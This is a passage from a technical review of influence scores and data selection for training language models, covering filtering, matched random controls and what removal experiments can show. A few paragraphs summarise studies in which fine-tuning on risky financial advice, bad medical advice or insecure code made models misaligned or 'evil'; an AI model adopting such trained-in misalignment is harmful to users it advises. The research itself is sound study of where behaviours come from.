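Selecting the text therefore improved performance about as much as doubling the training computation. The gain came mainly from tasks that resembled the targets. For example, accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Methods that selected text by its resemblance to books, Wikipedia and similar sources did no better than random selection.

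The doubling does not account for the computation used in scoring. Engstrom and colleagues used four scoring models, and each stretch of text has 1,024 tokens. By the formula above, computing all the gradients takes about three times as many operations as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, if that model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Assuming the benefit stays the same, a single training run would save more computation than scoring uses only for models above roughly 2.4 billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues argue that developers can store the results and reuse them for every later model trained on the same data, which spreads the computation across those models.

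### Selection for pretraining in 2026

Newer methods reduce computation by scoring text during training. *DAiSy* uses a score similar to TracIn, adjusted for the optimiser, and computes it during the ordinary training step for documents the model is already training on. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from a numerical summary of each document, so it can rank new candidates without running them through the model.

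Fan and Jaggi trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They used practice questions from five benchmarks as targets and evaluated the models on new questions from those five and three others. The table gives results for a 124-million-parameter model. MATES, an earlier method, trains a second neural network to predict influence. The similarity method picks documents whose summaries resemble the average summary of the target questions.

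| Selection | Average accuracy | Loss on target tasks | Loss on general web text | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 3.52 | 2.89 | 28.8 |
| MATES, best fifth | 43.6% | 3.44 | 2.89 | 76.8 |
| Similarity, best 1 in 64 | 46.4% | 3.13 | 3.32 | 43.5 |
| DAiSy, best 1 in 4 | 45.2% | 3.30 | 3.00 | 33.7 |
| DAiSy, best 1 in 64 | 48.5% | 3.04 | 3.28 | 43.4 |

With equal data, every method in the table had a lower loss on the target tasks than random selection. With equal computing time, MATES lost this advantage. Its loss had only fallen to 3.57 after 28.8 GPU-hours, the time random selection needed for the whole run. OPUS, which computes gradients for every candidate, was at 3.63 after about the same time. DAiSy kept its advantage. When it chose the best one in four candidates, it reached random selection's final loss with 1/7.6 of the tokens, although each step took 17% longer.

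For a model with 720 million parameters, choosing the best one in 64 raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 54.1% and increased computing time by 12%. Fan and Jaggi ran each condition with one seed, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain gains of five points at both sizes. Their GPU-hours exclude the time spent computing document summaries, which they did in advance for the whole corpus with another language model. A developer who trains only one small model would have to add that time.

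The reported overhead of OPUS varies widely between papers. Wang and colleagues give an overhead of 4.7% and an average accuracy gain of 2.2% over random selection on ten benchmarks. Fan and Jaggi measured steps 4.4 to 7.3 times as long as ordinary ones. The discrepancy may be partly because the papers used different models and implementations, and because the first overhead is in computation and the second is in time. Still, a claim that a method wins at equal compute depends on whose measurement of compute is used.

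The table also shows that the more selective DAiSy was, the better the model did on the target tasks and the worse it predicted general web text. In another experiment, Fan and Jaggi replaced the benchmark questions with ordinary web documents spread evenly over 16 topics. Selection then brought no gain, with average accuracy between 42.7% and 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for random selection. The scores evidently helped by shifting the training data toward a particular target, so a random sample was about as good when the target resembled the pool.

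The target doesn't have to contain benchmark questions. With 721 web documents of high educational quality as the target, DAiSy raised the larger model's average accuracy to 53.1%. However, random text from a collection that a classifier had filtered for educational quality gave 52.2%, so a filter that takes little compute achieved most of DAiSy's gain over unfiltered random text.

### Selection for instruction tuning

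In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on requests paired with good responses, and they often choose a small set of these examples to suit a particular task. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 to 10,000 examples and compared each selection method with three random subsets of the same size.

They first tested whether the rankings were informative. For each ranking, they divided the pool into ten groups by closeness to the target task and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, which compares gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest. With rankings based on the models' internal representations or on general text similarity, the loss showed no such consistent pattern.

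LESS had the lowest loss on the target examples at every budget and did best on three of the five tasks, though its advantage generally shrank as the budget grew. Random subsets often matched or beat other popular selection methods, especially with larger budgets. With a different pool of instructions, the methods that need less compute did as well as LESS or better on the tasks, even though LESS still predicted the loss well, so a lower loss does not guarantee better answers. In some cases, even the best selection did not improve on the model before fine-tuning.

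The rule for turning scores into a set also mattered. Ranking each candidate by its closest match to any target example consistently did worse than cycling through the target examples and selecting the closest remaining candidate for each. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the ranking rule serves only some of the targets. Both rules used the same gradients, so the difference again comes from a loss of variety.

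Nayak and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the advantage over random selection. One term in it is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the method represents them. LESS used 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this term by only 0.04%. The formula can explain the observed decline only if the examples vary in far fewer dimensions than that, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

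LESS needs a gradient for every candidate in the pool, which is a lot of computation when the goal is to train on only 500 of them. Using small models to select the examples can reduce it. Nayak and colleagues found that models with as few as 135 million parameters could select useful examples for much larger ones.

### More computation favours less filtering

Heavy filtering works best when there is too little computation to use all the data. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this for models trained on captioned images. A filter kept the 10% of the pool whose captions best matched the images. In short training runs, filtering raised accuracy on 18 tasks by an average of 7.5%. In longer runs, where the model trained on each remaining image about 32 times, filtering made the model worse.

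The best fraction to keep therefore grows with the training budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that this fraction grows as $C^{0.25}$ in one collection of web text and as $C^{0.14}$ in another, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation raises the fraction by a factor of 1.8 or 1.4, respectively. For runs of $10^{23}$ operations, the paper predicts that keeping the top 30% of the first collection and the top 10% of the second works best, whereas the top 3% works better in small runs.

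In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the extreme case of this trend. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time to find the lowest loss each dataset could produce, however much computation that took. With little computation, the unfiltered text performed worst. With enough computation, it outperformed all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters.

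This comparison has no random subsets, but it fits the decomposition into a size-only effect and a selection advantage. Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. The smaller amount does little harm when compute is scarce, because the model could not have trained on all the text anyway. With plentiful compute, losing text hurts performance more than the better quality helps.

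Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad text. Documents with their words in random order hurt the smallest model. But they improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Large models apparently learn something even from which words occur together.

The crossing point comes later for larger collections. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and predict a crossing point near $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computation is the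 limiting factor.

The prediction extrapolates from results on at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. It also covers only filters that use fixed rules or a quality classifier. Mohri and colleagues did not test influence scores, which can change as the model learns, so the crossing point for influence-based selection could differ.

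## Controls matched on more than the number of examples

A size-matched random control has the same number of examples as the selected set, but the selected texts may still be longer, harder or more repetitive, or come mostly from one topic, source or class. Any such difference could give the selected set an advantage over the control, even if the scores contain no information beyond it. Researchers can test for this by matching the control on more properties or by comparing the selected set with one chosen by a simpler rule.

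### Equal counts and equal amounts of text

In pretraining, developers usually cut text into sequences of one fixed length. Pythia's samples are 2,048 tokens long, so masking 100,000 of them removes about 205 million tokens no matter how the experimenter chooses them.

Fine-tuning examples vary much more in length. Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* matched the random control in its OLMo-3 experiments only on the number of documents. If each piece of financial advice in the risky-finance test had 100 tokens and each harmless conversation had 1,000, removing 6,000 random examples would remove 3.3 million tokens, half of the text. The EK-FAC selection, which contained more of the short finance examples, would remove 2.2 million, and the judge's selection only 0.7 million.

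With these invented lengths, the random control would lose the most text, so its size-only effect would be too large for a fair comparison and could hide a selection advantage. If the finance examples were longer, the control's effect would be too small, which could create a false selection advantage.

The right quantity to match depends on how the training program computes the loss. If it averages over all tokens in a batch, a long example counts for more than a short one. If it averages within each example first, every example has the same weight, and matching the number of examples comes closer to matching the amount of training.

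### Preferences built into the scores

Some differences between selected and random sets come from the scoring formula. Let $q$ be the gradient of the target measure, $g$ the gradient of a training example and $B$ the approximate inverse Hessian. Apart from its sign, the influence score is

$$q^{\top}Bg=\sqrt{q^{\top}Bq}\;\sqrt{g^{\top}Bg}\;\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients after the curvature correction. An example can score highly because its gradient points in the right direction or because the gradient is large. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{g^{\top}Bg}$, as in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, leaves the ranking to depend on direction alone.

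This kind of normalisation can favour short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their scores in a similar way and looked at the ten most influential sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of these sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation, because a single mention of a name makes up a larger share of a very short text.

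A high score can also come from a feature that merely accompanies the relevant one. In the same test, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Yu and colleagues showed that wording alone can distort the scores. They took a dataset of invented facts and added an equal number of documents worded like the test questions but containing no information about the facts. TRAK then found almost none of the documents that stated the facts.

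### Random sets with the same properties

One remedy is to draw random examples that resemble the selected ones. For each influential sentence in the grammar experiments, the researchers looked for unselected sentences with the same number of tokens, took the ten closest in average word frequency and picked one at random. They used each control sentence at most once. The lengths matched almost exactly, and the average word frequencies of the two sets differed by about 0.02 standard deviations. Length and word frequency therefore can't explain why removing the influential sentences did more harm than removing the controls.

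*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a control matched on topic. The researchers sorted web documents from OLMo-3's training data into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums. They scored about 5.7 million documents by their influence on four benchmarks, including SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Retraining a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch would have taken too much computation, so they used unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model forget chosen documents.

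Literature was the topic most closely tied to social reasoning. According to Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, unlearning the most influential literature documents lowered the SocialIQA score more than unlearning random literature documents. The project's website, *Capabilibara*, reports that across topics, unlearning the 200 most influential documents in a topic reduced performance by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning a random set five times as large from the same topic.

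The scores therefore reflected more than a document's topic. On the other three benchmarks, which test science reasoning and knowledge of science and social science, the effects were weaker, absent or reversed. Documents on the same topic can also differ in length, and unlearning a document may not have the same effect as never training on it.

Matching also changes the null hypothesis of the randomisation test. To test whether scores contain information beyond topic, the experimenter shuffles them only among examples on the same topic. Every random set then has the same number of examples from each topic as the selected set. Two such shuffles in a row give another within-topic shuffle, so the shuffles form a group, as Hemerik and Goeman's proof requires. To match on length, the experimenter can shuffle scores within narrow length bands. Picking close matches from the unselected examples,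 as in the grammar study, can balance the sets more closely but does not guarantee an exact p-value.

### Sets chosen by another rule

A control set can be chosen by a rule instead of at random. If the set selected by influence score has a larger effect than this control, the control's rule alone cannot explain the result.

| Control set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random examples of the same length | The selected examples contain more text |
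| Random examples from the same topic, source or class | The scores only found the right category |
| Lowest-scoring examples | Examples with large gradients matter, whatever their sign |
| Examples selected for another target | The examples affect the model in general |
| Keyword search | The examples share words with the test questions |
| Embedding similarity | The examples resemble the test questions in meaning |
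| Language model as judge | A reader could pick the examples from a description of the behaviour |

The lowest-scoring examples are informative because large gradients occur at both ends of an unnormalised ranking, where the predicted effects have opposite signs. In the *LoRIF* experiment, removing text from the two ends had opposite effects. In Kocijan and Bowman's experiment, training on either end was worse than training on random examples. A random set is still needed because the bottom set may be responsible for the whole difference between the top and bottom sets.

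Examples selected for another target were chosen by the same scoring procedure, so they share its bias toward short texts or large gradients. In the grammar study, most selected sentences mainly affected accuracy on the rule they were selected for, but removing them also lowered accuracy on other rules in the same grammatical category by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for rules in different categories. Related skills may depend on the same text, so an unrelated target makes a cleaner control.

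Experimenters can also subtract unwanted influence before selecting training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a grammatical test sentence minus their influence on its ungrammatical partner. The two test sentences share most of their words, so influence that comes from a shared topic or common word largely cancels. For reflexive pronouns and for words such as "any" and "ever", the subtraction was essential for finding training sentences that contained the construction.

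### Keyword search and direct evidence

The usual keyword control is BM25, a formula from search engines. It scores a text $d$ against a set of words $Q$:

$$\text{BM25}(d)=\sum_{w\in Q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{c_w\,(k_1+1)}{c_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell\right)}$$

Here $c_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the text, $\ell$ is the text's length, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The grammar study used $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$. With these values, a word's first occurrence in a text of average length counts 1, the second adds 0.43, and the total never exceeds 2.5.

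The researchers used all the words in the BLiMP pairs for a rule as $Q$. They removed the 60,000 top-ranked sentences that contained no direct evidence and retrained all five models. The table compares accuracies after removal for the five rules that also had a direct-evidence control, which removed 60,000 sentences containing the construction itself.

| Example of the rule | Random | BM25 | Direct evidence | Influential, without direct evidence |
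|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress (not *dresses*) crumples" | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (not *suffers*)" | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't (not *don't*) appear" | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted (not *smiled*) by Tina" | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| "No man has revealed more than (not *at least*) 5 forks" | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

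Across all 15 rules, accuracy averaged only 0.4 points lower after BM25 removal than after random removal. For every rule, accuracy was lower after removing the influential sentences than after BM25 removal, by a median of 14 points. The influential sentences also shared few more words with the test pairs than the random sentences did. Their average BM25 score was 15% to 33% higher than that of the random set and about half that of the BM25 set.

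Shared vocabulary therefore explains little of the selection advantage, but a stronger keyword search was possible. The test pairs contain many words unrelated to the rule, such as "couch", and BM25 gives rare words more weight. A search for "themselves" and similar pronouns might have found more useful sentences for the rules about reflexives.

The direct-evidence control is most informative for the sentence about Natalie, because it removed 87% of the direct evidence for that rule (60,000 sentences chosen at random). This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points more than random removal did, while removing the influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered it by 12.3 points more.

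Whether BM25 beats influence scores at finding relevant text depends on the task. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, all of BM25's top ten sentences for reflexive pronouns contained the construction, compared with at most 30% for influence scores. For sentences like "There are few cars", influence scores did better than BM25, reaching 86%. Yu and colleagues found that BM25 worked well on their invented facts because these contained distinctive names. They also note that earlier benchmarks give conflicting results about which approach is better, and differ in too many ways to show why.

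These tests measured whether a method finds text with a known property, which is easier than finding text whose removal changes the model. BM25 can be excellent at finding text with a known property even when removing the text it selects has almost no effect on the model, as in the grammar study.

### Similarity and a model's judgement

Embedding similarity compares the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts, so it can match texts that share few words. Its strength as a control varies by setting. In the experiment with 20 harmful training examples, similarity of internal representations was far better than influence scores at finding them when they were rare. On Yu and colleagues' invented facts, a version that used only the model's final layer at the last token performed poorly throughout. Even if influence scores beat one kind of similarity, another kind may perform as well as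 they do.

One control has a language-model judge select the examples, to test whether a plain description of the behaviour is enough to find them. Rosser and Lee gave their judge a scoring guide for each behaviour and refined its instructions by comparing its ratings with a stronger model's on 100 documents. In the risky-finance test, the judge's selection worked far better than EK-FAC's, so the influence scores did not improve on the description "risky financial advice".

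A judge can also fail because its instructions are poor, as may have happened with the feelings behaviour. Beating such a judge would show little about influence scores, so the experimenter should first check that the judge can find relevant examples in a case with a known answer.

### Repetition as a control

The texts that Chen and colleagues selected for induction heads were highly repetitive, so their influence scores might have been just a compute-heavy way to find repeated words. To test this, they added a second control to the insertion experiment on the smallest Pythia model. This control used the same inserted two-token and three-token sequences as the selected samples. They also controlled for domain and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are. The selected samples still strengthened the induction head most.

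This is evidence that the scores captured more than short repeated sequences and the general type of text, but other kinds of repetition could still explain the result. In an XML file, for example, whole blocks of text may recur hundreds of tokens apart, and a control matched on pairs and triples of tokens may not reproduce that pattern.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler target measure, based only on where the head attends. Samples selected with it had a weaker effect, so part of the advantage came from the choice of target measure.

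### When matching removes the effect

If repetition causes induction heads to form, a control with the same repetition as the selected examples should produce them just as well. So if the control had matched every aspect of repetition and the selection advantage had disappeared, this would not mean that the scores had failed.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million texts, 50,000 have passages that repeat over long distances, and each of these texts adds 8 units to a model's copying skill. Another 50,000 have only short-range repetition and add 2 units each. The rest add nothing. If contributions add up and the influence scores are perfect, the selected set is the 50,000 texts with long-range repetition, and removing it lowers the model's copying skill by 400,000 units.

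| Control set of 50,000 texts | Average loss from removing the control | Selection advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 375,000 |
| Random, but all repetitive | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Random, but all with long-range repetition | 400,000 | 0 |

The scores are equally accurate in all three rows. The advantage shrinks because each control contains more of what makes the selected texts useful than the one before, a problem statisticians call over-matching. In the last row, only the selected texts qualify, so the control and the selected set are identical.

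The selection advantage can be split to show how much a simpler description explains. Let $\bar f_k^{\,\text{match}}$ be the average result for the matched random sets, and as before let $f(S)$ be the result for the selected set and $\bar f_k$ the average for ordinary random sets. Then

$$f(S)-\bar f_k=\underbrace{\bar f_k^{\,\text{match}}-\bar f_k}_{\text{explained by the matched property}}+\underbrace{f(S)-\bar f_k^{\,\text{match}}}_{\text{added by the scores}}$$

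In the thought experiment, knowing that a text is repetitive accounts for 225,000 of the 375,000 units, and the scores add the other 150,000. An experimenter needs both kinds of control to calculate this split.

The ordinary random control tests whether the scores do better than chance, while the matched control tests whether they add anything to a simpler description of the data. If they don't, a developer who only wants to strengthen copying could select examples using the description alone. The scores may still have been useful for discovering that description. Chen and colleagues identified the role of repetition by reading the texts that their scores ranked highest.

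Whether to match controls on a property therefore depends on how that property could affect the target measure. The amount of text and the number of training steps are usually nuisances, so matching on them makes the comparison fairer. Repetition, topic and sentence structure may be part of what teaches the skill, so matching on them can hide their effect. For example, Matlin and colleagues' comparison with random literature documents can test whether the scores identify the most useful literature, but not whether literature is more useful than other topics.

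The same choice arises for grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the selected sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, across the 11 rules where the comparison was possible. Matching the random sentences on structure could remove much of the selected sentences' advantage, even if the scores correctly identified the useful sentences. It would also show whether the scores found anything that a search for those structures would miss, which the keyword control could not test.

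## What the comparison can show about particular examples

If a selected set has a larger effect than its random controls, the influence scores contained information about which examples matter. Even a large difference does not establish other claims that researchers often make: that the model needed these examples, that they were enough to produce the behaviour, that each one contributed, that they are special, or that the rest of the data doesn't matter.

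### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of examples is necessary for a behaviour if a model trained without the set doesn't show the behaviour. It is sufficient if a model trained only on the set shows the behaviour. Removing a set means training on the rest of the data, so a set is necessary exactly when the rest is not sufficient. A removal experiment therefore doesn't show whether the removed set is sufficient.

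Suppose that only two training examples, A and B, are relevant to a question about where Ada was born. In one case, both are copies of the same sentence, which gives her country of birth. In the other, A gives the town where she was born, and B gives the country that town is in.

| | A and B are copies | A and B each give half of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without A | Answers correctly | Fails |
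| Model trained without B | Answers correctly | Fails |
| Model trained without both | Fails | Fails |
| Is A necessary? | No | Yes |
| Is A sufficient? | Yes | No |

Removing both examples has the same result in the two cases, so an experimenter who only removes the whole set can't tell them apart.

Most behaviours come in degrees, so the experimenter has to decide in advance what level counts as showing the behaviour. Some claims of necessity mean only that the behaviour became weaker or appeared later. Chen and colleagues call their high-scoring samples necessary for induction heads because masking them delayed the heads' formation, and sufficient because adding extra copies sped it up. Neither conclusion follows under the definitions above, since the heads eventually formed without the masked samples and also formed without the extra copies. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the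 final formation of the heads as a "collective property" of the training data.

Researchers can search directly for a small set of training examples that is necessary for a single prediction. Ilyas and colleagues define an image's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes models misclassify that image on average. They estimated the data support of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, and for a fifth of them the estimated set contained fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images. When they retrained models without the estimated set, the models misclassified the test image in more than 90% of the 300 cases.

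These estimates are upper limits, because the search might have missed a smaller set that also works. They also depend heavily on the scores used to choose which images to remove. With the best of the other methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, changing the predictions for the same fifth of the images took more than 600 removals. A prediction that stays the same after 600 images are removed is therefore not necessarily robust.

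### Redundant examples

Near-duplicates are common in real data, and they make each other look unimportant. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on questions and answers. Their data contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group had an original record and four copies with one token of the answer replaced.

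Each of 1,000 models was trained on a random half of the data. A record's self-influence is the difference in average loss on that record between the models that had seen it and the models that had not. The models also answered each question, and their answers were compared with the true ones using BLEU, which scores overlapping words and phrases from 0 to 1.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
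|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Match between generated and true answer | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence on the record ÷ second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique ones, but the models reproduced the answers in them about five times as well. This is because about 15 in 16 of the models that had not been trained on a given record had been trained on at least one of its four near-duplicates. Someone who removed the records with the highest self-influence to stop a model from repeating its training data would therefore start with the ones it reproduces worst.

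A language model may still be able to complete a text word for word after every exact copy is deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

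Some of these passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data or shared shorter stretches with other texts. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the model could still complete only about 1% of the passages. So whether a passage seems necessary can depend on what the experimenter counts as another copy of it.

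Documents can be redundant even when their wording differs. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus teach a behaviour and that any 100 of them are enough. A set of documents is necessary for the behaviour only if it contains at least 901 of the 1,000, because removing fewer leaves at least 100. Removing the 500 most influential documents therefore leaves the behaviour intact, although it comes entirely from these 1,000. Any 901 of them form a necessary set, so singling out one such set as the documents responsible would be arbitrary.

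*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses a similar case. Its simplest model has $r$ groups of $m$ interchangeable examples, and the loss rises by $\rho$ for each group that has no example in the training set. If $m$ is at least 2, removing any single example has no effect, because another member of its group remains. With ten groups of 100, removing any one of the 1,000 examples leaves the loss unchanged, but removing a whole group raises it by $\rho$.

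The Shapley value instead averages the effect of adding an example over every order in which the examples could arrive. An example lowers the loss only if it comes first in its group, so each receives $\rho/m$. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small artificial dataset. The only point with a non-zero effect when removed alone was the one that formed a cluster by itself. It also had the highest Shapley value, but points in larger clusters still received some credit. The effect of removing one example therefore depends on both what the model learns from it and how easily other examples can replace it.

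### Faster learning or a different end point

A set of training examples can change how fast a model learns without changing what it eventually learns. Suppose a skill reaches the level $1-e^{-rt}$ after training for time $t$, and removing a selected set lowers the rate constant $r$ by a fifth.

| Training time, in units of $1/r$ | Skill with all data | Skill without the selected set | Difference |
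|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 86.5% | 79.8% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |

If the experimenter counts 60% as having the skill, the selected set looks necessary at time 1 and irrelevant at time 10. Yet the model trained without the set takes 1.25 times as long to reach any given level. When curves have this shape, the ratio of times describes the effect better than the difference in performance at any single checkpoint.

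To claim that a set affects the end point, the experimenter has to train until both curves have levelled off. The grammar experiments came close to this, since accuracy was still lower after 40 passes through the data. The induction-head experiments mostly showed a delay. In such a case, the set could be necessary for the head to form by step 1,500 without being necessary for it to form at all.

### Did every member matter?

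The entire effect of a selected set can come from a small part of it, such as 100 of 1,000 examples. In the risky-finance test, 29% of the examples that EK-FAC selected were harmless conversations, which were not the source of the misalignment. An experimenter who didn't know where the examples came from might have blamed every selected example.

Members of a set can also have opposing effects. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, re-examined a finding that rugged terrain has helped African economies compared with those elsewhere. Removing the Seychelles from the data changed the estimate by 0.077. Removing Lesotho as well partly undid this, leaving a still sizeable change of 0.046.

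Testing the members one at a time can be just as misleading in the other direction. In the earlier example, each of three identical copies supplies 0.3 of the curvature in its own direction. According to a formula from *Most Influential Subset Selection*, removing all three has 21 times the effect of removing one. Each copy seems minor when removed alone because the other two still constrain the fit.

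Even without such interactions, the effect of removing a single example is usually too small to measure. Suppose removing 1,000 examples lowers the rate of a behaviour by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points per example. If runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect of 0.01 points with 80% power takes about 630,000 runs per condition.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found, by averaging over many runs, that such tiny effects can still be real, but testing parts of the set is more practical. If the experimenter divides the 1,000 examples into ten random groups of 100, each group accounts for about 1 point, and detecting that effect takes roughly 63 runs per condition. Dividing the examples by score instead would show whether the effect is concentrated near the top of the ranking. Neither design can show that every example in a group mattered.

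### Sufficient sets and the rest of the data

To test sufficiency, the experimenter trains on the selected set alone or adds it to data that doesn't produce the behaviour. *Concept Influence* reports such a test with Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that several methods ranked as most influential could make the model significantly more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

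This shows that a fifth of the data can be enough to produce the trait in this model. But the model had already been trained on a huge amount of other text, so the result may not hold for a model that starts from random weights. Being sufficient also doesn't make a set unusual, since even a random 5% of the data was enough in the career-advice experiments. A claim that a particular set is sufficient therefore needs a random set of the same size for comparison. This comparison is also needed when the experimenter adds examples to other data, as Rosser and Lee did to restore refusal.

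In *Concept Influence*, models trained on the full dataset showed less of the trait than models trained only on the selected examples, which suggests that the unselected data matters. The remaining examples may have counteracted the trait, or the longer training may have had some other effect.

Unselected examples often account for much of the total effect, even as measured by the influence scores. In the smallest Pythia model, Chen and colleagues found that the top tenth of the samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of their total influence on an induction head. The average sample in the top tenth was therefore up to nine times as influential as the average sample among the rest. But the other nine tenths still accounted for at least half of the total, which fits the finding that the heads can form without the top samples.

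To claim that the rest of the data is irrelevant to a behaviour, the experimenter would have to show that adding it to the selected set doesn't change that behaviour. The rest of the data could still be essential for everything else the model does.

### The ten largest of 1,000 ordinary numbers

Examples chosen by influence score can have a larger effect than random sets of the same size without being different in kind from the rest of the data. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten largest come from the same distribution as the rest, but they average about 2.64, so removing them lowers the mean by $10\times2.64/990$, or about 0.027. Removing ten random numbers typically moves the mean by about 0.003.

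The selected set therefore has more than eight times the typical effect of a random set, and it would rank first among any realistic number of random sets. Yet all 1,000 numbers came from the same distribution, so the ten largest differ from the rest only in being larger.

The randomisation test correctly gives a tiny p-value here, because ranking the numbers by size clearly provides information about their effects. But the p-value provides no evidence about whether the ten numbers had a different origin.

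The contrast grows with more data. With 100,000 numbers from the same distribution, removing the largest 1% again lowers the mean by about 0.027, but removing 1,000 random numbers typically moves it by only 0.0003. The ratio rises from 8 to 84, so a very large advantage over random sets may mostly reflect the size of the sets.

In statistics, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, define the most influential set as the one whose removal changes a result most, among all sets up to a given size. They approximate it by ranking the data points by influence score and removing the top ones, much as researchers do in removal experiments on neural networks. By definition, removing the exact most influential set has at least as large an effect as removing any random set of the same size. Finding such a set shows that the search method worked, but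 it doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the data.

Broderick and colleagues showed that the largest change from removing a share $\alpha$ of the data is approximately the spread of the influence scores times a shape factor, which depends on the shape of their distribution and is at most $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. For the mean of standard normal numbers, the spread is 1 and the shape factor for the top 1% is 0.027, which gives the shift above. For any other distribution with the same spread, the shift could be at most about 0.1. The shape factor generally doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows, so a small share of the data can still have a noticeable effect even if the statistical model is correct and there are no outliers.

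One example is a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. In the original estimate, access to the loans lowered business profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars. Removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars. Such reversals are easiest to produce when the estimated effect is small compared with the variation in the data.

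### Testing whether a set is unusually influential

To find out whether the ten largest numbers are special, we have to compare them with the ten largest in other samples of 1,000. Removing the ten largest usually lowers a sample's mean by 0.024 to 0.030, so a drop of 0.027 is unremarkable. A drop of 0.04 would suggest that some of the numbers came from a different distribution.

Researchers usually have only one dataset, so Konrad and Kuschnig developed a test for linear regression that creates the comparison from the remaining data. The experimenter excludes the suspected set, divides the other points into blocks and finds the most influential set in each block. The results, corrected for the smaller size of the blocks, show how large the maximum influence tends to be when the data contain nothing unusual. The p-value is the probability, under that condition, of a maximum at least as large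 as the observed one.

The calculation uses extreme value distributions, which describe the largest of many random quantities. If the data have heavy tails and the set stays small as the dataset grows, the maximum influence follows a Fréchet distribution, in which very large values are fairly common. If the tails are light, or if the set grows, but more slowly than the dataset, the maximum influence follows a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are rare. The same influence can therefore be excessive in one dataset and normal in another.

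| Dataset | Points removed | Change in the estimate | Excessive influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes of 32,561 adults | 325 | 0.062 to 0.099 | No |
| 20,800 law students | 77 | −0.041 to 0.112 | No |
| 20,800 law students | 17 | −0.041 to −0.022 | Yes ($p=0.019$) |
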